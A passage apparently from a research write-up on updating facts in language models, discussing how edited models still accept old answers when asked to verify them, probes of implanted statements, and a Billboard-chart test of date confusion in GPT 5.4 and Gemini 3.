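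When asked an open question, the models switched to the new answer, so a test with only such questions would have made the updates look complete. But when asked whether a given answer was correct, the models accepted the new answer and still accepted the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state and attribute it to the training data, which never states that the old answer is now wrong.

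Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake, since a disease can have two cures. Separate scores for relations that allow only one object would therefore help. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe, which classified the original and implanted statements separately, generally marked the original as false after document training. Their documents describe a whole alternative world, which may displace the old fact better than ten short sentences do.

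Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 using the weekly Billboard song chart. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than a song that had held the same rank one week earlier or later. This difference faded when the songs came from charts five weeks apart. Gemini 3 Flash confused songs from later weeks with the correct one about as often as songs from earlier weeks, which looks more like uncertainty about dates than an old answer persisting after an update. An edit with a known date would distinguish the two, because the test could include questions about what was true before the change as well as what is true now.
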